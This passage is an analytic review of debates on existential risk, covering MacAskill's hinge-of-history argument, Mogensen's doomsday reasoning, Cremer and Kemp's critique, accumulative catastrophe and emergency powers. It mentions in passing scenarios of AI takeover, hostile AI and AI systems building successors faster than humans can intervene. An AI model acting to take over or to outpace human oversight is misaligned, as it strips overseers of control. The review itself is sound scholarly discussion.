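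These thresholds show how much Thorstad's argument matters in practice. In the simple model, even a permanent risk of 20 percent per century leaves a future worth 400 years, so a pessimist who trusts the experts should oppose faster science even if they think the danger will never end. Someone who trusts the superforecasters should oppose it only if they expect a future worth more than about 140 centuries, which in the same model requires a risk below about 0.7 percent per century. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but the tournament's short-range results gave little reason to prefer either group's forecasts of extinction.

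## Whether this is the most influential time in history

Work on existential risk competes for money with other good causes and with saving the money to be better spent later. The wisest choice depends partly on whether people alive now have exceptional influence over the long-run future, as the hinge of history hypothesis claims.

### Acting now or saving for later

MacAskill measures influence by the expected good from direct spending, leaving out investment, because he wants to know when people should spend. He calculates that at a real return of 5 percent a year, savings would grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If that return were one percentage point above the growth rate of the world economy, their share of the world's wealth would also grow sevenfold.

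The relevant figure depends on what the money will buy. It is 17,000 for something whose price stays the same, such as a vaccine, but closer to seven if future donors have to outbid everyone else for influence over governments and institutions. In the second case, spending now is the better choice only if the present is more than seven times as influential as the later period.

High existential risk doesn't greatly reduce the expected value of a long-term fund. If the risk were 20 percent per century, people would have a 64 percent chance of surviving for 200 years, and the fund's expected value would still be about 11,000 times the original sum. But the money can't prevent a catastrophe that happens while it is still invested.

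### The chance of being among the most influential

MacAskill first argues that, before anyone looks at the evidence, people today are extremely unlikely to be among the most influential of the astronomical number who will ever live. This argument relies on Bostrom's Self-Sampling Assumption, under which people should reason as if they were a random sample from everyone in some relevant group. For example, if 5.4 million people live in Scotland, a Scot who knows nothing else should put the chance of being one of the 100 funniest at 1 in 54,000.

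If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. With only 100 trillion to come, it is 1 in 100 million. Overcoming such a low starting probability would take extraordinary evidence. A clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by about 3, and evidence that multiplies them by 100 counts as decisive. Going from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 requires multiplying the odds by about 10 million. MacAskill doubts that the case for a time of perils is nearly that strong, because it consists of informal arguments that few outsiders have examined.

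MacAskill also finds the hypothesis "fishy". Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely improbable, but a dealer who sees a jumbled order has no reason to doubt the shuffle. But if the cards come out in perfect order, probably nobody shuffled them. Similarly, people who conclude that they live at the hinge of history should suspect their reasoning, since everyone notices the events of their own time. MacAskill quotes Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rest of China, calling the opportunity "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

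In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, an EA Forum post that he later developed into a book chapter, MacAskill (2019) put the probability that this is the most influential time at between 0.1 and 1 percent, though he called the range made-up and unstable. One of his calculations starts with a 1 in 100,000 chance that the present century is the most influential. If one century in a hundred would seem the most influential to the people living in it, the fact that this one does raises the odds by a factor of at most 100, to about 1 in 1,000.

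### Objections to the low starting point

These tiny probabilities depend on MacAskill's assumption of a very long future, which Mogensen drops. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the present generation, 7.7 billion people in his example, is the last. The chance of being among the million most influential people from now on is then at least

0.1 × 1/7,700,

or 1 in 77,000, which is 13 trillion times MacAskill's smallest figure. A very large expected population doesn't make the probability tiny, because the cases with few future people dominate the calculation.

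This corrects the arithmetic, but it supports the hypothesis less than the size of the change suggests. Nearly all of the 1 in 77,000 comes from cases in which hardly anyone lives after us, so few later people could be more influential. The correction leaves open whether people today have unusual influence if the future is long.

Toby Ord addressed that case more directly in a reply under the 2019 post, where he argued that MacAskill's starting point rules out too much. If people alive now could prevent an extinction that would otherwise happen this century, everyone in the long future would owe their existence to them. So anyone who starts by treating such influence as almost impossible must also, before learning anything about weapons or pathogens, treat preventable extinction this century as almost impossible.

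Ord preferred a starting probability that declines over time, because an early extinction or permanent lock-in of values rules out a later one. He used Laplace's law of succession, which says that if something has not happened in *n* trials, the chance that it happens in the next is

1/(*n* + 2).

After 2,000 centuries of *Homo sapiens*, this gives about 1 in 2,000 for the coming century. Ord preferred to count people rather than centuries. He estimated that about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive today, which raises the figure to about 5 percent, or 2.5 percent on a variant he favoured. Evidence only as strong as MacAskill's clinical trial would raise the 5 percent to about 14 percent.

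MacAskill answered that the same rule would give the first person who ever lived an even chance of being the strongest person ever. If that person knew that only three people would ever exist, their chances of being the most influential would add up to only 75 percent, although one of the three must be the most influential. The result also depends on whether the count begins with humans or with mammals. Ord said he would use the rule only for events that block later ones, not for traits like strength. He conceded that the simplest version of his rule gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that nothing decisive would have happened by now.

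The answer therefore depends largely on which of these two starting points is chosen, and neither is clearly right. Other critics on the EA Forum made an argument that avoids this choice. If humanity has a long future, being alive this early is already very unlikely. Among a trillion trillion people, the chance of being one of the first 100 billion is 1 in 10 trillion. But people can tell that they are early, assuming they are not in a simulation, because nobody has settled another star. If about a tenth of the first 100 billion people are alive now, being in the most influential generation is only about ten times as surprising as being early. The evidence for influence then has to raise the odds by a factor of about ten, rather than ten million, as long as there is some reason to expect influential times to come early.

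This is the best reply to the argument from low probability, and MacAskill accepts much of it. He agreed with Ord that the present's distinctive features, such as its earliness and small population, could outweigh his choice of starting probability. One forum critic added that a low starting probability is also a problem for the case for saving. If money reliably compounds, the earliest people can do the most good by saving it, which would make them exceptionally important.

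### Whether later people will know better

MacAskill's second argument is that influence has grown with knowledge and should continue to grow. A well-educated European in 1600 thought witches could summon storms and mice came from piles of straw. He did not know about asteroids, could not have done anything about them, and probably thought slavery was natural. MacAskill would rather such a person had passed his money on to people today than tried to improve the distant future himself. He thinks the same probably applies to people in 1970, who had never heard of nuclear winter.

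If people in 2200 will know much more than we do, we should pass our money on to them. A donor with a 60 percent chance of using the money well should give it to a successor with an 80 percent chance, if success would do the same good in either case. MacAskill does not conclude that people should save forever, because knowledge will eventually grow more slowly and each delay leaves less of the future to improve.

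Opportunities to gain influence may also improve in the future. MacAskill imagines an auction of other solar systems where most bidders care little about profits thousands of years away, so patient buyers could acquire enormous influence cheaply.

Carl Shulman replied under the post that when people know less, the best opportunities are also still available. Smallpox eradication did far more good for its cost than most global health work does today, and founding a field such as AI safety achieves more per person than enlarging it by 1 percent later. Computing pioneers such as Alan Turing had discussed the dangers of AI, so someone who wanted to protect the distant future could have started work on them decades earlier. Shulman thought that even a donor in 1600 could have done well by supporting the growth of science.

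Mogensen points out that MacAskill's second argument also implies that the present is the most influential time so far, which his first argument gives him reason to doubt. MacAskill says little about whether people in, say, 1200 had more influence than people in 800. The evidence for a long upward trend mostly compares recent times with everything before them.

The definition also leaves it unclear whose beliefs count. MacAskill says that "expected good" depends on our own probabilities. We know that cowpox protects people against smallpox, so by those probabilities a farmer in 1600 could have done enormous good by deliberately infecting his neighbours with it. His ignorance made him unlikely to try, but it did not reduce the good he could have done. Mogensen suggests fixing this by asking what past people would have chosen if they had tried to do the most good according to their own beliefs,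 and then judging that choice by ours.

A harder problem is distinguishing spending from investing. MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investment, but seems to count changing an era's values as direct spending. He cannot define investment as paying for benefits in the distant future, because everything funded by people who care mainly about the distant future would then count as investment.

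Mogensen also argues that a rise in the value of spending does not favour saving if the value of saving has risen just as fast. Suppose that a unit of direct spending did 1 unit of good in 1800, 2 in 1900 and 4 in 2000, and that a unit of saving did the same. Spending would have become steadily better, but saving would never have beaten it. This is a fair objection to inferring too much from the trend, but the example is hard to reconcile with how saving ordinarily works. If money does more good every century and also earns interest, saving it should beat spending it, unless someone is likely to steal, tax or misuse it first. That is a serious possibility over 200 years. A 1 percent chance each year of losing the whole fund reduces its expected growth from 17,000-fold to about 2,300-fold.

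### One planet and fast growth

MacAskill grants that two unusual features of the present make it more influential. One is that everybody lives on one planet. A single disaster could reach everyone, and any sum of money is a much larger share of total wealth than it would be in a civilisation spread across the galaxy. People can also communicate with almost anyone else almost instantly, whereas a message to the nearest star takes more than four years.

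He thinks this should greatly raise the probability of the hypothesis, but not enough. As Thorstad also argues, settling other planets would give little protection from a hostile AI. People may also remain on Earth for thousands of years, and even if they settle the solar system, a light signal can cross the asteroid belt in about an hour. The advantages of living close together could therefore last very long.

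The other feature is fast growth, which MacAskill considers the best argument for the hypothesis. The world economy was growing by about 3.5 percent a year when he wrote. If it grew by 2 percent a year for 10,000 years, there would be 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Fast growth must therefore be brief. While it lasts, people work through the possible inventions quickly and are more likely to find one that decides the future. MacAskill says that anyone who sees even a 10 percent chance that the most influential time is one of fast growth should see at least a 10 percent chance that the present is among the most influential 10,000 years.

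But ten thousand years is too long a period to be much help to a donor who could save for 200 years. Both features will probably describe the next few centuries as well as this one. Rapid change also makes long-term plans less reliable, which reduces the influence of people who care about the distant future.

MacAskill's own evidence partly weakens this reply. He argues that humanity may stay on Earth for a long time, citing signs that growth in the leading economies is slowing and that population may fall by the end of the century. If these signs are right, the fastest change may be happening around now, and money saved for 2200 would be spent after that period had ended.

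### How MacAskill changed his mind

By 2025 MacAskill had moved a long way towards the view he once criticised. In a March interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he co-founded, he described two ways of predicting the future. One is to assume that the present is ordinary and broad trends will continue, and the other is to work out what is driving events. He had informally compared their results and thought the second had done better on Covid-19, the arrival of vaccines, solar power and AI progress.

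He also gave a reason to think the next five to ten years are "a special time". Investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once, so progress should be unusually fast while that growth lasts. He acknowledged that superforecasters do not generally share his views.

A good forecasting record addresses part of the worry about fishy reasoning, but it can't overcome a very low starting probability. If people who reasoned this way wrongly identified a time as the hinge only once in a thousand times, someone who started at 1 in 100 million would still end at about 1 in 100,000. MacAskill's new confidence makes sense only if he now starts with a higher probability or has a weaker claim in mind.

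MacAskill's later work suggests a weaker claim. In a 2020 interview, *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he separated two questions, whether a short period settles most of how the future will go and whether a donor's money does the most good now. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), an essay by MacAskill, mainly addresses the first question. He expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

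A single dominant power could write a constitution, build AI systems whose goal is to enforce it, and keep copies of the original system to check that its successors still had that goal. Rulers might stop dying, or might choose the values of the next generation. MacAskill thinks these changes would remove the main reasons past regimes and moral codes did not last.

A third is far less than the "almost everything" that MacAskill called extraordinary in 2019, but it is a huge share for one century out of a possible billion years. This doesn't mean that money does more good now than it would in thirty years, when people may understand the dangers better, but it does make saving for two centuries look much worse. If a century of technological progress takes only a few years, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues it could, the money might become available long after the important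 decisions are made. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill argued for working now on the character that companies give their AI systems, because choices made today may influence the character of much more powerful ones.

### The doomsday argument

In MacAskill's original argument, a long future is a reason to doubt that people today are exceptionally influential. One can also argue in the other direction, that if people today are exceptionally influential, the future is more likely to be short.

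The older doomsday argument, which Brandon Carter and John Leslie developed, is based on a person's place in the order of births. Suppose that either 100 billion or 100 trillion people will ever live, and that someone gives the smaller total a 5 percent chance. By Mogensen's estimate, roughly 60 billion people were born before that person. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the chance of having that exact place is 1 in 100 billion if the total is small and 1 in 100 trillion if it is large, so it is 1,000 times as likely if the total is small. This raises the odds of the smaller total from 1:19 to 1,000:19, or a probability of 98.1 percent.

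Many philosophers reply with the Self-Indication Assumption, which says that people should give more weight to possibilities in which more people exist. A world with 1,000 times as many people gets 1,000 times the weight, which cancels the effect of birth order. But this principle also has an absurd consequence. Bostrom imagines two theories of physics, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who accepted the principle could tell physicists that the theory with more observers was almost certainly true, and that they didn't need an experiment to decide between the two.

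Mogensen answers that the philosopher also knows "I am here now". Under either theory, exactly one person occupies that place and time. If there are a trillion times as many observers, a random observer is a trillion times less likely to be that person. The two effects cancel, so the physicists should run their experiment.

He then argues that once people have taken their own location into account, they learn nothing new about how long humanity will last from their place in the order of births. Anyone whose location would be occupied even if humanity died out soon was obviously born before the people who will exist only if it survives. The doomsday argument treats birth order as further evidence, which in effect counts the same evidence twice.

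### Importance as evidence of extinction

In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen replaces birth order with importance. A person's importance is the largest expected difference any action open to them could make to the total value of human history. It does not depend on success, so people who could have prevented extinction but did not try were still important.

Mogensen supposes that 10 billion people live during the time of perils, and that only they have the high importance that comes from being able to affect humanity's survival. They would make up a tenth of all people if the total were 100 billion, but only a ten-thousandth if it were 100 trillion.

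| | 100 billion people ever | 100 trillion people ever |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 5% | 95% |
| Chance that a random person is this important | 10% | 0.01% |
| Product of the two | 0.5% | 0.0095% |
| Probability after learning of one's importance | 98.1% | 1.9% |

Someone who was 95 percent confident that humanity would survive the dangerous period should therefore become about 98 percent confident that it will not. Mogensen thinks this argument succeeds where the older one fails, because "I am here now" does not imply that a person is more important than everyone who comes later. Importance is therefore new evidence, and the weight for larger populations cannot cancel it because that weight already cancels the evidence from location.

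Bostrom objects to the doomsday argument because its result depends on who is included in the group from which people imagine themselves drawn. The same objection might apply here. Mogensen replies that every inference from frequencies requires choosing a group, so this is no special reason to reject the argument.

A better objection is that the figure of 0.01 percent treats important people as equally likely to turn up anywhere in history. If humanity's most important period tends to come early, while humanity is small and on one planet, people who already know they are early should be much less surprised to find themselves important. If there is a 1 percent chance that the important period in a long history falls now, and the other figures are unchanged, the probability of a short future rises from 5 to about 34 percent. With a 10 percent chance, it does not rise.

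### Doubting that people can affect the far future

Mogensen looks for other ways to avoid the conclusion that humanity is unlikely to last long. If existential risk stayed high, people today would be ordinary, but the same conclusion would follow. Risk could also fall for a very long time and rise again when the stars stop shining in about 100 trillion years. The danger today might then be close to the average, but people today would still be unusually important because they could save far more future lives than people near the end.

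He tentatively prefers to avoid the argument's conclusion by becoming much less confident that anyone can affect the far future. The problems may be so large and complicated that nothing people do has a lasting effect. He compares humanity to a herd of triceratops watching an asteroid fall towards the Gulf of Mexico. People that powerless would not be important, so the argument would not apply.

Doubt that anyone can reduce the risk of extinction must be nearly total to rule out extraordinary influence. If 100 trillion people might live, someone who could cut the risk by one in a billion would save 100,000 lives on average. It is easy to believe that most individuals cannot do even that, but much harder to believe that no one can. Kennedy's decision not to invade Cuba may have prevented a nuclear war, although it is little evidence of what an ordinary donor can achieve with a thousand dollars.

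## Criticism of the framing's politics and methods

Most of the disputes so far concern how large existential risk is, how long it will last and what people can do about it. Other critics object to the terms used in these disputes, such as "humanity", "potential" and "catastrophe". They think these words contain assumptions that affect which dangers researchers study and which remedies they recommend.

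### Whose potential is at stake

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that a small group with unusual values founded the study of existential risk and built those values into its definitions. They call this outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and identify three beliefs in it: transhumanism, which values the chance for people to become, or create, beings with far greater abilities; total utilitarianism, which aims for as much wellbeing as possible, including that of people who would otherwise never exist; and strong longtermism, which holds that effects on the far future often matter most.

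Cremer and Kemp's best example is Bostrom's 2013 definition, which counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. Under this definition, a world where people lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technical progress would belong in the same category as extinction through nuclear war. They expect most people to reject this and are probably right, although their evidence is indirect. They cite a survey in which 23.6 percent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. But Cremer and Kemp accept that a philosopher who rejects utilitarianism can still think extinction would be terrible.

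Ord leaves open what humanity's "potential" is. He wants humanity to make itself safe first and then decide together what future it wants, a stage he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell whether humanity's potential is safe without knowing what it is. This problem is less serious than it looks, because people can agree that some outcomes are terrible without agreeing on the best one. Nearly everyone would count extinction and permanent worldwide slavery as terrible. They would agree less about a lasting return to life without farming, which Ord counts as an unrecoverable collapse. Cremer and Kemp doubt that everyone who values freedom or equality would find such a future abhorrent.

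They recommend studying the probability of extinction and of large disasters separately from the ethics. The 2022 forecasting tournament did roughly this by having forecasters estimate the chance that a tenth of humanity would die and the chance that the population would fall below 5,000. But those questions didn't cover a permanent dictatorship, which most people would also want to avoid.

Cremer and Kemp also want citizens' assemblies to judge policies for reducing existential risk. They rely partly on a computer model in which diverse groups solved problems more accurately than groups of similar people who were individually better at solving them. The model is weak evidence that an assembly would understand engineered pathogens. A better reason is that people who will bear a risk should have a say in whether anyone takes it, although an assembly gives no vote to future generations.

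The field has also changed since Bostrom's early papers. Beard and Torres describe three waves of research, the first techno-utopian, the second longtermist, and the third drawing on disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Cremer and Kemp's criticism applies much better to the first two than to the third, though those two produced most of the field's famous books.

### Who creates the danger

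When Ord compares humanity to a reckless teenager, he spreads responsibility over eight billion people, but Kemp holds far fewer people responsible. CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, quotes his view that nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies share a source, "secretive, unchecked, power". In the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he names the military-industrial complex, big technology companies and the fossil fuel industry.

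Kemp is clearly right about nuclear weapons, which only nine governments have. Only a few companies can build the most advanced AI. Climate change fits his account less well. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (Kemp, 2023) blames the delay in cutting emissions mainly on the fossil fuel industry and the wealthy people who benefit from it. But billions of other people burn fossil fuels, and many of them vote against higher fuel prices.

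If human nature is the cause of the danger, as Persson and Savulescu think, a remedy has to reach nearly everyone, but if the cause is a few powerful organisations, a treaty between nine governments or a law for a few companies might remove much of it. Even if an organisation is responsible, though, another might behave no better in its place. A company that stopped building AI, for example, might just lose its customers to a rival. Kemp's account would also become less accurate if thousands of small groups gained the ability to make a deadly pathogen, as Rees and Bostrom fear.

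Cremer and Kemp find a related fault in the assumption that technology will advance whatever anyone decides. They point out that writers who blame new technology for most of the risk seldom propose stopping it. In 2020, for example, Ord recommended research into safe AI rather than a delay in developing AI. Cremer and Kemp cite weather warfare as evidence that states can give up a technology. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 treaty seems to have ended most research into such methods. However, weather weapons are much easier to give up than AI, because nobody expected to make large profits from them.

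Some critics now blame the AI companies. In November 2026 the physicist Michael Nielsen took his popular online textbook on neural networks offline because he did not want to train people for laboratories he believes are "knowingly endangering all of humanity". In *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (blogging as nescio13, 2026) agrees with Nielsen about the laboratories. He also complains that a newspaper interviewer never asked MacAskill how far the effective altruism movement, which has done much to publicise existential risk, is responsible for the danger.

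### Catastrophe without a decisive event

Most discussions of existential risk are about single events that could kill everyone, such as a pandemic or an asteroid strike. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, think this is too narrow and propose a formula based on disaster studies:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

The hazard is the external source of harm, such as a volcanic eruption. Vulnerability is a weakness that makes a society more likely to succumb, such as widespread distrust of the authorities. Exposure is the extent to which the two meet. In a "boring apocalypse", vulnerability and exposure matter more than the hazard.

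Suppose, to use invented numbers, that two severe shocks happen every century. If a healthy society has a 1 in 1,000 chance of never recovering from each, the risk is about 0.2 percent per century. If debt, distrust and weak institutions raise that chance to 1 in 20, the risk is almost 10 percent, even though the shocks are no worse.

Liu and colleagues worry that governments will choose simple technical remedies, such as more capacity to make vaccines, and leave harder problems alone. A remedy for one danger can make others worse. AI surveillance, for example, might catch someone engineering a pandemic but make nuclear war more likely by revealing where a rival keeps its weapons.

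Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, applies similar reasoning to AI. She calls the usual view "decisive" because it involves an abrupt disaster, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. On her "accumulative" view, many smaller harms weaken society until a modest shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In her hypothetical scenario for 2040, personalised propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals use hijacked household devices to attack power grids, surveillance is almost universal, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs.

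These harms could plausibly reinforce each other. For example, surveillance provokes resistance, and governments respond with more surveillance. It is much harder to establish that a resulting collapse would be permanent, because societies have collapsed many times and people have eventually built new ones. For an accumulative catastrophe to be permanent, something would have to prevent people from rebuilding again.

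The historical evidence that vulnerability matters is stronger than the evidence that it could end civilisation. Kemp describes two similar droughts in the Maya city-state of Caracol. The city got through one with few signs of breakdown, while the other coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis. The largest difference seems to have been that war and inequality had divided the city by then. But Caracol's crisis did not endanger humanity. A modern collapse might be worse, because countries depend on each other for food, fuel and medicine, and there might be no unaffected neighbours to help.

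Kemp's clearest example of interacting dangers involves a proposal to cool the Earth by injecting reflective particles into the stratosphere. If a nuclear war or a pandemic stopped the injections, decades of warming would occur within years, when the survivors were least able to cope. Someone who listed war and climate change separately would miss this danger unless they had thought of the combination.

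Dangers might also overwhelm governments by arriving too close together. Nielsen imagines that the atomic bomb, biological weapons, the ozone hole, climate change and the twentieth century's other technological problems had all appeared in 1901, followed by an equally difficult set in 1902 and every year after. He thinks the world would have become extremely unstable. Schliesser is a little more hopeful, because governments did deal with several of these problems at once, even across ideological conflicts. He adds that having a few superpowers that could tell everyone else what to do helped.

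Ord can accommodate much of this criticism. In *The Precipice* he distinguishes existential risks from risk factors, which make a catastrophe more likely without necessarily causing it. Smoking, similarly, contributes to several fatal diseases but is not one of them. Ord measures a factor by how much lower the total existential risk would be without it, and his high figure for war between great powers is a measure of this kind.

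The contributions of different factors to existential risk can't be added up, because a single catastrophe may require several of them. If a 5 percent risk exists only while great powers are hostile and companies are racing to build AI, ending either the hostility or the race would remove the entire risk.

Cremer and Kemp object that Ord's distinction depends on whether somebody can tell a story in which a danger kills everyone directly. They think this favours AI over climate change, because data rule out many stories about the climate but few about machines that don't exist yet. This is a good reason to distrust the distinction, but Ord's way of measuring a risk factor doesn't depend on it. His method is also close to Cremer and Kemp's own recommendation to ask how much a process raises the overall chance of extinction.

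Kasirzadeh quotes Ord's description of a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". But a decisive event need not be sudden, since a slow decline can also pass a point of no return. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what researchers should study. Kemp argues that even climate scientists neglect the worst cases. In a survey of United Nations climate panel authors, more than 60 percent expected at least 3°C of warming by the end of the century, but less than 10 percent of the mentions of temperature rise in the panel's reports concern warming that large.

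### Emergency powers

Political scientists use the word "securitisation" for moving an issue out of normal politics and into national security, where people accept measures they would otherwise refuse. Warnings about the end of humanity are well suited to this. Cremer and Kemp fear a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use a catastrophe, or the threat of one, to increase their power.

Cremer and Kemp have some strong examples. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and the act supported years of mass surveillance. Fear of a sudden nuclear war led the country to give the president alone the power to launch its nuclear weapons. They also cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments used more emergency powers, even after accounting for the disasters' severity. This is only a correlation, and badly governed countries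 might both use more emergency powers and lose more lives.

Fear of nuclear war also led to arms control, so warnings of extinction can restrain governments as well as empower them. The effect depends largely on the remedies proposed. Besides his plan for worldwide surveillance, Bostrom has discussed pre-emptive attacks. He gives the example of a country that decides to develop, outside any international control, tiny robots that could destroy the biosphere. He says other countries would have to treat the decision itself as aggression. A government that wanted a war for other reasons could use the same argument.

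In a passage quoted under the title *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"*, Torres objects that longtermists give themselves a "moral excuse" to dismiss or minimise future atrocities. The arithmetic shows why someone might worry about this. If 10¹⁶ people could live in the future, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million saves ten billion lives on average. Anyone who relied on that calculation alone would accept the deaths of a billion people to achieve that reduction. If only the eight billion people alive today count, the same reduction saves 8,000 lives on average.

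The excuse therefore comes from the value placed on the far future, not from the claim that risk is high, which a person can accept without being a longtermist. Longtermists can also hold that some acts are wrong whatever their expected benefits. But governments don't need a theory about the far future to abuse an emergency; the legislators who wrote the Patriot Act, for example, were not longtermists.

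Ord himself warns against some of these dangers in *The Precipice*, advising readers not to exaggerate the risks, be fanatical or take irreversible actions unilaterally. The last warning reflects a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that ten countries could each start cooling the planet, that doing so would be a mistake, and that each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it a good idea. If any of them can act alone, the chance that the cooling goes ahead is 65 percent. If six have to agree, the chance is about 1 in 7,000.

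Requiring agreement helps much less if everyone shares the same mistaken fear. This is also a problem for Cremer and Kemp's hope that democracy will prevent extreme measures. They point out that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely, but the US Senate passed the Patriot Act by 98 votes to 1. An assembly with more time to deliberate might have done better, if the government had been willing to wait.

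### Whether warnings distract from present harms

In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks today. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this complaint into two claims: that talk of existential risk has some effect, such as increasing hype and investment in AI, and that this effect draws attention away from present harms. Either claim could be false. For example, the success of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk of existential risk.

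Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep them uniform.

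The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's answers. A dash marks a combination for which the article gives no result.

| Belief about AI | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can cause existential harm (1–5 scale) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| It can cause immediate harm (1–5 scale) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harms are likely (1–10 scale) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
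| Immediate harms would be serious (1–10 scale) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they had tested, only the two figures in the top row and the +0.18 were clearly different from zero. The −0.42 matters because distraction would produce a fall like this, but it narrowly missed the usual standard of significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The margin of error in that experiment runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so any distraction of this kind was probably small. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

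The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make readers stop caring about bias or lost jobs. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of years of such headlines, or about how governments respond. Regulators have to divide limited staff between dangers, even if people can be very worried about both at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

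Concern about existential risk could most plausibly distract from AI's present harms by diverting money. According to Cremer and Kemp, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million to work on potential risks from AI by December 2021, though not all of it concerned existential risk. Whether this reduced funding for work on present harms depends on what the donors would have funded otherwise, which might have been malaria nets rather than research on biased algorithms.

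Warnings of extinction may also have too little effect to distract many people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that such warnings have not led to lasting public pressure on governments. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health.

The two causes also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harm AI already does to society and politics can make other existential risks worse. For example, if AI-generated falsehoods weaken trust in public health officials, reducing those falsehoods would help voters now and might save lives in a later pandemic. But the overlap is only partial, since a ban on biased hiring software would do nothing to stop an engineered virus.

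### How much evidence a warning needs

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of CSER, thinks that critics such as the editors of *Nature* ask for too much evidence. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Because dismissing a real threat to humanity would do far more harm than investigating an imaginary one, he places the burden of proof on those who want to set the concern aside.

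Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its boosters fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, while its engineers put the actual chance at about 1 in 100. Price suggests that the limit for a technology that threatens everyone should be at least as strict as commercial aviation's safety record, which is roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights.

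Taken literally, the principle makes impossible demands. To keep expected deaths as low for eight billion people as NASA's target did for seven people, the chance of disaster would have to be below about 1 in 100 trillion. No argument could establish that, because the argument itself might be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how this affects any very small estimate. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is flawed. If the chance of disaster given a flaw is also 1 in 1,000, the overall chance is about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure.

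If no very small estimate is trustworthy, somebody could demand action against any imaginable disaster by making it sound bad enough. Price replies that experts put the risk from AI far above the tiny probabilities that cause this problem. Many experts do, but Cremer and Kemp answer that this doesn't resolve the problem for other speculative dangers, and they would set a minimum standard of plausibility. The research on AI might not meet a strict standard. According to Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026), Jascha Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support.

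Price's principle works best as a rule for deciding what to investigate. If people used it to choose policies, it would apply equally to any remedy that might lead to lasting tyranny, so it would not automatically favor emergency measures.

Investigation has sometimes ended a fear. Schliesser, in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science* (2026), recalls that astronomers after Newton worried that the solar system might be unstable. Their efforts to find out led to new mathematics and showed that it was more stable than they had hoped. He doubts that any discovery could do the same for climate change or AI. People disagree about who should pay to limit warming and how much risk to accept, and AI systems may soon build their successors in ways that humans cannot follow in time to intervene.

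He may be too pessimistic about the climate, since better measurements have already changed some estimates. But people who accept the same finding can still differ in how much it alarms them. When scientists narrowed the range of likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, Ord was relieved that the highest values had become less likely. Kemp called the news mixed because the same research had all but ruled out the lowest values.
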